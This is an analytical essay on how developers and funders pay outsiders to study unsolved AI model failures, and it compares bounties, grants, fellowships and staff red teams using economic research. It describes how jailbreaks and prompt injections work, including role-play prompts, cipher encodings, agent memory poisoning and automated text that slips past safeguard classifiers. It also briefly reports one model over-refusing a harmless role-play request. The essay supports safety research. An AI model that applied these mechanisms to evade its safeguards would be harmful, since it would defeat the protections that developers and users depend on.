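# Paying outsiders to study unsolved AI model failures: bounties, grants, fellowships and staff red teams

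## Failure classes, attack mechanisms and four ways to pay for finding them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Developers, the companies that build these models, then train them further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. People who set out to defeat that training often succeed. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does, and developers, governments and philanthropies now pay people to red-team AI models.

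Funders pay researchers in four main ways. An open bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw. A directed grant pays in advance for a project on a topic the funder has chosen. A fellowship supports a person for a period of research. A staff red team does the work for a salary. All four fund research on attacks, but they may not produce the same knowledge, because a researcher can make a model fail without learning why. When nobody knows how to fix a weakness, explaining the failure may be more useful than finding it.

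### Exploits, classes and mechanisms

An exploit is one input or procedure that makes a particular model fail. A failure class is a family of failures that share a cause. Most of the literature covers two classes, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something the developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads and obeys while doing the user's task.

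*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) illustrates the difference between an exploit and a failure class. Within ten days in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser) in four different ways, including by poisoning an agent's memory. Constantin traced all four exploits to the same flaw, which could have remained even after a developer fixed each one.

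A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it throughout a long task. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the British government's jailbreaking team, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with getting a model to produce a one-off toxic output. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a single trick, but it is still an exploit, and the person using it may not know why it works.

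An attack mechanism is a general explanation of why a set of exploits works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely. It sorts jailbreaks "mechanism-first" into four families, eight categories and seventeen types, according to how each one manipulates the model, and treats the hazard, meaning the harm that might result, separately. The American standards agency NIST publishes a similar scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) to give the field a common language. Testers can use these catalogues to specify which attacks a test covers, but the categories only describe what the attacker does. A mechanism in the full sense also identifies what about the model lets the attacker succeed.

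### What makes a class unsolved

A failure class is unsolved when no known defence holds against an attacker who adapts to it. A defence can stop every attack on a list from last year and still fail against a real attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack. Twelve published defences failed when Nasr and colleagues applied a standard from computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

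Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why a lasting defence against jailbreaks is so hard to build. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers studied a narrower problem, in which the attacker could change each pixel only slightly and succeeded if the program mislabelled the picture. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Jailbreaks are harder to defend against because the attacker can use any text, "harmful" has no formal definition, and the best attacks often come from people rather than from a search procedure that a defender could run in advance.

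Defences have still improved. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about forty times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. Davies estimates that such a pair would take roughly ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later. The improvement was uneven, and one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse took about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The institute has also found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

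Results from 2026 show how much depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI, a research and testing organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as relayed by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported, which may be part of why the released model later withstood FAR.AI's tests. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

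Rando and colleagues distinguish between the average case, where defences have improved, and the worst case, where they have barely improved. "Unsolved" refers to the worst case. Similarly, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### One prompt and its explanation

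The best-known explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, models that their makers have long since replaced. One of the thirty attack methods it tested was a role-play prompt, then among the most popular on a public site for sharing jailbreaks. The prompt was tried on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. It succeeded on 97% of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3.

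Somebody who had only the prompt could not have said why. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, both rooted in how developers train models.

They call one of them competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text. The model then sometimes gives the unsafe response. The role-play prompt worked this way, by giving the model many instructions about how to play its part.

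The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than developers use for safety training. It is therefore bound to understand some forms of input, such as unusual encodings, in which it has never learned to refuse harmful requests.

To test the idea of competing objectives, the researchers neutralised the one ingredient in attacks based on it that should matter if the idea is right. On GPT-4, one attack's success rate fell from 22% of requests to 6%, and another's from 25% to zero. The number of requests was small, but the direction is clear. They then combined several weaknesses in new attacks and tried the strongest on 317 further requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. One combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3.

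The theory was a weaker guide to individual attacks. Several attacks that followed directly from it did poorly, and one failed on every request put to Claude. The researchers could use the theory to decide where to look, but not to calculate how often they would succeed.

### Three tests for a mechanism

The difference between the role-play prompt and the 2023 account suggests three tests for whether research has found something new about a mechanism.

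1. Explanation. The research identifies why the attack works, and taking away the supposed cause makes the attack fail.
2. Prediction. Someone who knows the mechanism can tell in advance that an attack will succeed on models or tasks not yet tried.
3. Survival. The knowledge still holds after the developer has patched the original exploit.

The prompt fails all three. It carried no reason with it, nothing in it would have told its users that it worked on two models and not on a third, and a patch left it worthless. The evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, since every role-play attack failed on it. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still got through. That is survival in the relevant sense. (A developer who removed the underlying cause would make the mechanism obsolete too, but that would be a cure,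 and it would count in the mechanism's favour.)

The 2023 account meets the standard for explanation, with a reservation. Wei and colleagues could not see the commercial models' training data or inner workings, and they write that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

Explanations of this kind are best tested by prediction, because after any successful attack one can say that safety training failed to generalise to it. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a small study of one model, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that techniques which mostly failed alone did much better in combination. They interpret this as support for mismatched generalisation. It may be, but the result would fit competing objectives about as well.

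### How the 2023 account has held up

GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and it applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain text. Wei and colleagues made the testable prediction that more capable models would have more weaknesses of this kind, so making models bigger would not cure jailbreaks and might make matters worse.

Three years later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, to Claude models of differing strength and measured how well the models still answered hard science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, because the stronger Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku could not.

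The channels did multiply, but they may not stay open, because developers now screen the main model's inputs and outputs with a separate model called a safeguard classifier. In the same study, most of the jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's classifier. The one that got past it nearly every time, with hardly any loss of performance, came from an automated search for text that misleads the classifier. The 2023 account is about the safety training of the model itself and covers this kind of attack less fully, although Wei and colleagues did warn that filters less sophisticated than the model they guard would fail.

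Davies's observations also fit the claim about scale. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to deliberate investment by developers.

Other papers now routinely use the two causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by them, and *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) starts from them and looks for the parts of the network responsible, which is the sort of direct evidence that was missing in 2023. Frequent citation doesn't confirm the account, though. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers a refinement of it, calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are still insufficiently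 understood, and that assessment seems about right.

### Why developers buy exploits

A developer with a product on the market has good reason to want exploits, with or without an explanation of why they work. Engineers can reproduce an exploit, block it, and run it again on the next model to check that it stays blocked. For example, OpenAI says it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real gain for users, but an attacker needs only one request to succeed, and Astra still fails to refuse about one in twelve in these tests.

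Patching can teach a model to recognise what an attack looks like but not what makes it work, and a count of blocked exploits will not reveal this. Claude v1.3, for example, refused even a harmless request when it was framed as role-play. Maple and colleagues may have seen something similar in 2026. Across eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), known types of jailbreak raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They suggest that these three models may have been reacting to the features of the jailbreak and not to the harmful request inside it. They recommend that developers be told about the general failure but that the benchmark's prompts stay secret, so that nobody can train against the test.

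One more exploit in a known class adds little to the field as a whole. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post addressed to academics, draws a comparison with the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. After one paper made the technique famous, security researchers did not publish hundreds more overflows. The work that mattered found fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw, or defences against it. A later version of the post on ICLR Blogposts includes colleagues' reply that incremental work draws people in and builds up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The post largely accepts this but maintains that the same people could usually do more good on other problems.

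The colleagues' reply has some merit, because researchers can use exploits to identify a mechanism. Zhu et al. took their 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red teams and published papers. No single jailbreak could have shown that jailbreaks degrade stronger models' performance less. Showing that required a varied collection and someone with the time and access to run all of it against several models.

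A varied set of attacks matters more than a large one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of prompt injections may be one attack repeated thousands of times, and that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack.

Explaining an attack mechanism also doesn't require a new exploit. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) applies a quantitative model from physics to a well-known attack, which amounts to trying many variations of a request until one gets through. The model can be used to compare how safe different systems are and yields advice for defenders, though it gave developers nothing new to patch.

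### Four ways to pay

The table gives the usual form of each arrangement, though individual programmes differ from it, sometimes a good deal. Staff red-teaming has two rows because it varies so much by employer.

| Structure | Who chooses the question | What triggers payment | What access the researcher gets | Who bears the cost of failure | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | The sponsor sets the target; the hunter picks the method | A flaw that the sponsor accepts as qualifying | Usually what a customer has, sometimes a test version | The hunter, who earns nothing for a failed search | Usually the sponsor controls disclosure |
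| Directed grant | The funder picks the topic; the applicant designs the project | Approval of a proposal, before the work starts | Public and open-weight models; more if a developer agrees | The funder | Usually the researcher or university, with freedom to publish |
| Fellowship | The fellow and a mentor, within the programme's field | Selection of the person | As for a grant, often with computing power | The programme, and the fellow's career | Usually the fellow and mentor, who hope to publish |
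| Staff red team at a developer | The employer | A salary | Potentially everything, including unreleased models and safeguards | The employer | The employer, who decides what to publish |
| Staff red team at a government institute or testing firm | The institute, or the firm and its client | A salary | Whatever the developer grants, or public access | The taxpayer, or the firm and its client | The institute or firm, within its agreement with the developer |

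The trigger for payment looks like the most important column. Under a plain bounty, Wei and colleagues could have claimed money for their strongest prompts. They would have earned nothing extra for the experiments that explained why the prompts worked by removing one ingredient at a time, and *Escaping Alignment* would have earned nothing. Money in advance makes such work affordable, but it also funds plenty of work that leads nowhere. The near-identical jailbreak papers that the blog post complains about came from academics, who are rewarded for publishing rather than with bounties.

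These arrangements also differ in the access they give researchers. Bounty hunters attack the real product without seeing the model's internals. Outside academics can study those internals, but generally only in open-weight models. *Escaping Alignment* covered only open-weight models of intermediate size, partly because computing power was limited and partly because the terms of service of commercial models prohibited the work. A developer's own staff can attack the product and examine the model's internals, but they need their employer's consent to share their findings.

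Government teams fall between these positions. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It has also switched off some protections so that the institute could test the rest one at a time. This is far more access than a bounty hunter usually gets. The institute answers to a government rather than to the company, but it still depends on the company for access. A testing firm may depend on a developer for both access and fees, unless it works as FAR.AI did on its leaderboard and publishes a ranking in which some developers rank poorly.

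In practice the arrangements overlap, so it is hard to credit a discovery to any one of them. Nasr and colleagues included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from two universities, people from the attack-competition organiser HackAPrompt, and a researcher affiliated with the MATS fellowship programme. They also drew on an online contest with over 500 participants.

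## What economic models and experiments say about paying for discovery

A bounty pays a researcher for results, while a grant or a salary pays whether or not results come. Economists have modeled how this difference should affect what people choose to look for, and they have tested the idea in the laboratory, in biology and in software. None of their studies concerns attacks on AI models, so the findings apply here only by analogy. But red-teamers face the same kind of choice, because they can rework a jailbreak that already succeeds or look for a weakness nobody has described, though that search usually fails.

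### A known method and an uncertain one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use a familiar method, whose chance of success is known, or try a new one. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed, but a success in the first period makes it the better choice for the second. After a first-period failure, the researcher can return to the familiar method. Economists call sticking with the familiar method exploitation (unrelated to software exploits) and trying the new one exploration.

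Suppose that the known method succeeds half the time in each period. The new method succeeds with a chance of 0.3 at first and 0.8 after a success. The expected number of successes is then:

- known method in both periods: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- new method first: 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.59 = 0.89

A researcher who earns a fixed sum for each success, as under a plain bounty, will stay with the known method. Raising the sum makes no difference, because it multiplies the expected pay from both methods equally. If the funder instead pays only for a success in the second period, the new method offers a 0.59 chance of payment and the known method 0.5, so the researcher tries the new method.

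Someone who did nothing in the first period and used the known method in the second would also have a 0.5 chance of payment. The reward must therefore be large enough for an extra 0.09 chance of success to justify the effort of exploring.

When a single researcher works for two periods, exploring produces fewer successes than the known method, so a funder who only counts successes would not want it. By Manso's formula, the new method would need a first-period chance of success of about 0.385 to break even. Exploring becomes more worthwhile the longer the discovery stays useful. If the new method keeps its 0.8 success rate, exploring gives an expected 1.48 successes over three periods, compared with 1.5 for the known method, and 2.07 over four periods, compared with 2.0. Sharing the discovery also makes exploring more worthwhile. In a team of three working for two periods, one member can explore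 while the others use the known method, and all three can switch if the new method works. The team's expected total is then 3.07 successes instead of 3.0.

So a bounty hunter with a long time horizon might explore even when paid per success, but only if the hunter can keep earning from the discovery. A patch, or a rule against paying twice for the same kind of flaw, would cut those earnings short. The hunter also usually earns nothing when other people use the discovery, though much of an attack mechanism's value comes from that use.

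In Manso's full model, the funder cannot see which method the researcher is using and must infer it from the record of successes and failures. The cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore pays nothing for a success in the first period, partly because the known method is more likely to produce one, and partly because the second period will give the funder more evidence of what the researcher did in the first. It pays for success in the second period, including success after a failure.

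Sometimes the cheapest contract even pays for failure. With the numbers above, an early failure is 1.4 times as likely under the new method as under the known one (0.7 against 0.5), whereas two successes in a row are slightly less likely (0.24 against 0.25). An early failure is therefore better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried the new method. If that method also takes enough extra effort, the cheapest contract pays for early failure and pays more for later success, so that the researcher doesn't simply idle. A researcher who fails twice can then earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

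A funder also has to make the promise in advance. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for keeping someone on the known method, but getting someone to explore costs more with short contracts, and is impossible if the new method takes much more effort than the known one. The threat of dismissal after an early failure makes it cheaper to keep people on the known method. It could help or hurt exploration, because it discourages idleness but also makes the known method more attractive.

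Long commitments do better than bounties in this model, but it assumes a lot. It assumes that the funder and researcher agree on the odds, which people who pay for attack research rarely know. It also assumes that both methods produce the same thing, a "success". The model describes where people look, and it doesn't distinguish between making a system fail and explaining why it failed.

### Work that is easy to count

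That difference fits an older theory better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer pays more for one task, workers shift effort to it from the others. A fixed wage may then be best, even if the employer has an accurate measure of output and workers respond strongly to money. A strong response can make matters worse because it pulls more effort away from the tasks the employer isn't measuring.

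Exploits are easy to count because a reviewer can run each one and see whether the model fails. An explanation takes longer to produce and to judge. If a sponsor pays $5,000 for an exploit and nothing for the explanation, a bounty hunter who spends an hour on controlled comparisons gives up the money that hour might have earned from finding exploits. Doubling the bounty doubles that lost income. A salaried researcher earns the same for an hour of either kind of work.

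This argument for salaries relies on people doing a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus. It applies beyond bounties, since a university that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish is also paying for something measurable.

Under both theories, paying researchers for each success as it comes can lead them away from discovery. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning supports weak incentives instead, while Manso's supports strong incentives that arrive late.

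### Three contracts at a lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) compared these arrangements in a laboratory at Harvard. Its 379 subjects each ran a simulated lemonade stand, normally for twenty rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, which allowed more than six million combinations. A letter from a fictional previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried selling anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell at the school, with a sweeter, cheaper and less lemony drink that was pink instead of green.

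The main comparison involved 144 people on three contracts. One group earned a fixed wage, another earned half the profits from all twenty rounds, and the third earned half the profits from the last ten rounds only.

| Contract | Selling at the school in the last round | Choices away from the business district, first ten rounds | Average profit per round (laboratory francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 |
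| Share of all profits | 40% | 51% | 96 |
| Share of profits from the last ten rounds | about 80% | 82% | 111 |

The third contract, a mixture of the other two, produced better results than either, and its subjects earned less on average.

People on the fixed wage were free to explore, and many did, but not very carefully. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other groups, and only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% on the delayed contract. Many admitted afterwards that they had tried to put in as little effort as possible, though others took full notes for no extra money. The fixed wage still led more people to the school than a share of all profits did, though the evidence for that gap is weak (p = 0.09). The evidence that the delayed contract did better than each of the others is much stronger.

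Ederer and Manso also tested whether people explored more under the delayed contract simply because they took it as a hint that they should. They showed another 70 subjects both profit-sharing contracts and had them roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who rolled the delayed contract, 69% finished at the school, against 39% of those who rolled the ordinary one. Both groups had seen the same two contracts, so a hint cannot explain a gap that large.

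Two further groups worked under the delayed contract, but the experiment would end after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were too low by then. Participants could reach the threshold without exploring. In the group without severance pay, 47% of choices in the first ten rounds were away from the business district, compared with 82% under the delayed contract alone. Only 45% of those who continued past round ten finished at the school. In the group promised severance pay if they were cut, the two figures were 59% and 65%. A fellow or grantee whose funder decides on renewal after a year by counting papers is in a similar position, and might well choose a safe project for the same reason.

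Ederer and Manso also ran a game that copies the two-period model almost exactly. In each period, thirty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between staying at home and prospecting for gold on one of two mountains. One mountain paid out half the time. The other cost slightly more to prospect and was either rich, paying out every time, or barren. When the second mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 9 of the 30 subjects tried it in the first period under ordinary profit-sharing, compared with 24 when they were paid only for the second period.

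This game also shows when paying more for results can get people to explore. At 35%, starting on the uncertain mountain gives 1.025 expected finds against 1.0 on the known one, so a large enough share of the gold will cover the extra cost of exploring. Subjects received 10% of the gold, but Ederer and Manso calculated that ordinary profit-sharing would have to offer 27% to make a risk-neutral subject explore. In the earlier worked example, no payment for results is high enough, because exploring yields fewer successes in total. A large bounty can therefore get people to explore when the harder search is already nearly worthwhile, but it does little to encourage a search whose benefits come after the payments stop or go to other people.

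Delayed pay can also be a mistake. When the uncertain mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, 17 of the 30 subjects on the delayed contract stayed at home in the first period. The funder's expected profit was about 59 nuggets, compared with 76 under ordinary profit-sharing. A funder who thinks there is almost nothing new to find should pay by result.

Because these experiments assigned contracts at random, they can show that the contracts caused the differences, which none of the field evidence can do. But they lasted about an hour, and subjects at the lemonade stand earned $24 on average. The designers had also made sure that there was something worth finding at the school. The discovery was a better place to sell lemonade, and subjects were not asked to explain why it was better.

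### Patient and impatient funders in biology

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that one anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of the project. By his own account, the grant would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong results in time.

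Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two funders. The NIH's standard grant supports a specified project for three to five years, and its reviewers often want substantial preliminary evidence first. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, chooses people and leaves them free to change direction. It typically appoints them for five years and usually renews at least once. If it doesn't renew, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money.

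HHMI's first review also seems to be as lenient as its reputation suggests. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review and 28% at the second. A scientist's achievements during the previous term predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first. That is close to the best policy in Manso's model, which is to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended mostly on NIH grants. They dropped people with no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%.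 Papers in the most-cited 5% rose by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% rose by nearly 97%.

HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If HHMI were merely picking people who were about to do well, we would expect fewer of these failures. The keywords on their papers were also newer, and overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work. Together, this suggests that the scientists were exploring new directions.

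The study was still not an experiment. HHMI's judges may be good at spotting scientists who are about to try something new, and the economists could adjust only for what they could observe. HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar of funding they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. HHMI provided longer appointments, freedom to change course, better feedback and larger budgets all at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

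The study helps compare kinds of advance funding for attack research, but it provides no direct evidence about bounties. A directed grant with fixed deliverables resembles the NIH's arrangement. A fellowship chooses people, as HHMI does, but one that lasts only a few months lacks HHMI's patience. HHMI also chose accomplished scientists, most of them close to a tenure decision, so the same freedom may not produce the same results in a fellowship for newcomers.

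Timing is also a problem. The HHMI scientists' output did not pull ahead until four or five years after their appointment, and developers replaced the models that Wei and colleagues studied in less time than that. A funder who waited five years might get a deep explanation of systems that nobody uses any more. Waiting is therefore riskier here than in biology, which is an argument for choosing questions whose answers will outlast particular models.

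### When a larger crowd helps

The best evidence in favour of paying for discovery through open competition, which has looked like a poor method so far, comes from *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011). It analyses 9,661 software contests to see what happens as the number of competitors grows.

When more people enter a contest, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work hard, but it is more likely that at least one of them will find something exceptional. The same economists called these the competition effect and the parallel search effect in an earlier paper, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, which used data from the contest platform TopCoder.

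A bigger field tends to make the results worse when contestants have a fairly good idea how to solve the problem, because the loss of effort outweighs the benefit of having more searchers. When it is very uncertain which approach will work, the benefit is larger than the loss, and the best entry gets better as the field grows.

Suppose, for example, that each contestant has a 2% chance of solving an obscure problem, independently of the others. With ten contestants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, and with a hundred it is 87%. Even if the larger field discourages contestants so much that each one's chance falls to 1%, the chance that at least one of the hundred succeeds is still 63%. On an easier problem, where each contestant has a 50% chance, five contestants are enough to make the chance of at least one success 97%. Adding another ninety-five can hardly improve on that and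 may discourage everyone.

Breaking a well-defended model is much more like the obscure problem. Nobody knows in advance which attack will work, and one success is enough, so the sponsor cares about the best attack, not the average one. This evidence suggests that a sponsor who wants to know whether a strong defence can be broken should let a great many people try, and that a small salaried team would be a poor substitute.

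This is consistent with Manso's model, which has one researcher and one known method. In a crowd, people know different things. An approach that would be a risky experiment for a machine-learning engineer may be routine for a linguist or a fraud investigator. A contest can therefore try many unfamiliar approaches even if all the entrants stick to methods they already know. The sponsor also pays only the winners, so entrants bear most of the cost of their failed searches.

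The benefit depends on contestants trying different things. If they all start from the same published jailbreak, a hundred of them may search little more widely than ten. Zorz's report on repetitive prompt injections is a reason to worry about this. The crowd is also effectively smaller than the number of entrants if a handful of contestants account for most of the successes.

Boudreau and his co-authors measured how well contestants solved problems, and the equivalent of a solution here is an exploit. An open contest may be the best way to get the first example of an attack that nobody has thought of. Explaining the attack is a different task, and the contestant who found it has no reason to stay and do that after collecting the prize. Other researchers can do it if the organisers keep all the entries and let them study them.

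### Google triples its top reward

The closest test in security comes from Google, which pays outsiders to report flaws in its ordinary software and services. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, but rewards for the least sensitive products hardly changed. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), several of whom were at Google, study the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. They use company records of 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

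They calculated how strongly the supply of bugs responded to money. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% rise in the average payment goes with 10% more bugs, and a lower figure means a weaker response. The top tier covers bugs in the products where a flaw would do the most damage. "High merit" reports are those that Google's reviewers thought exceptionally good.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
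|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The total rose by only 37%, although payments had nearly tripled. The number of the most valuable bugs rose by a far larger percentage. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding most of the easy bugs they could, while some could have found harder ones but hadn't thought it worth the effort.

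The intervals are wide because the bug counts are small. The monthly rates imply about six top-tier bugs in the eighteen months before the change and twenty in the six months after it. For high-merit bugs, the counts are about 27 and 34. The top-tier response is very probably strong, but the estimate of 7.24 is imprecise. For high-merit reports, the interval extends below 1, so supply may have grown proportionally less than pay. Bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity increased by between five and six a month, but with an elasticity of only 0.26.

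The evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase is also uneven. It is good for top-tier bugs, which jumped when the rewards changed, but weaker for the total, where the corresponding test was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate programme in October 2024, the total no longer rose, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. Two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same had no significant change in any type of bug.

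Most of the extra high-value bugs came from veterans, who had sent Google reports before. Newcomers contributed much of the rise in the total. Their number didn't increase, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think the programme attracts two sorts of people. Some come across a bug while using a product and report it for modest pay, and a higher reward makes little difference to them. Others hunt bugs for a living and choose the programmes that pay more.

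It is hard to tell how much Google's gain improved security as a whole. The researchers knew of no other major programme that raised its rewards during the period, so some of the productive newcomers may have stopped looking for bugs in other companies' products. The study could not measure how many did.

Even so, these results count in favour of bounties. Google raised the rewards for difficult targets relative to easy ones, and experienced hunters moved towards the difficult ones. In the worked example where a higher price changes nothing, every reward is multiplied by the same amount. A sponsor of AI bounties could presumably do as Google did by paying far more for an attack unlike any it has seen than for a variation on an old one, provided that its reviewers can tell the two apart.

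It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Hunters seemed to find fewer top-tier and high-merit bugs later in 2025, possibly because they had already found the more accessible ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and hunters had begun sending in large numbers of AI-written reports, so the later figures are hard to interpret. Google also sometimes gives grants to its best outside researchers or invites them to special events, and Wang and colleagues excluded the bugs that came out of these. One large grant in December 2024 drew leading hunters away from their ordinary bounty work, so the measured effect of the higher rewards is probably somewhat too small.

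The high-merit label is the closest thing in Google's records to a measure of new knowledge, though it isn't very close. An exceptional report probably does explain how the flaw arises, and Google considers a report's quality when it sets the payment, so a bounty can reward some explanation. But the label doesn't require a new kind of flaw, so a hunter could earn it with an excellent account of a familiar mistake in a product where nobody had yet noticed it. The label also doesn't show whether other people could use the report to predict further flaws, or whether anything in it remained useful after the fix.

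The last of these matters less for ordinary software than for AI models. An engineer who understands why a particular bug occurs can usually fix it, so a good report and a fix are most of what Google needs. When a model failure belongs to an unsolved class, the underlying weakness remains after the patch. Reviewers would have to check months later whether the report had helped anyone find or prevent a different attack to know whether the bounty had produced knowledge of that weakness.

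## What bounty, grant and employment terms pay for and let people publish

A sponsor's rules limit what a programme can produce, however skilled the entrants are. A bounty that excludes jailbreaks pays nobody to study them. If entrants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covers all their findings, they can't publish an attack or explain publicly why it works. The table compares the 2026 rules of six programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

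| Programme | What it pays for | Jailbreaks | Top reward | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded | No maximum in the rules | Almost anyone |
| Anthropic, private | Universal jailbreaks that get answers to set biology questions | Included | $35,000 | Applicants with relevant experience |
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | Excluded | $172,000 with bonuses | Almost anyone |
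| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Excluded | $7,500 | Almost anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed test | Included | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | Excluded | $30,000 with bonuses | Almost anyone |

### Flaws that a company can fix

All four public programmes exclude jailbreaks. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic asks anyone who finds one to email a separate address and mentions no reward. OpenAI excluded them from its first bounty in 2023 because, it said, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and take a great deal of specialist research to investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google also wants to hear about jailbreaks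 but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

This is a reasonable position for a company that is buying repairs. It also shuts out unsolved failures almost by definition.

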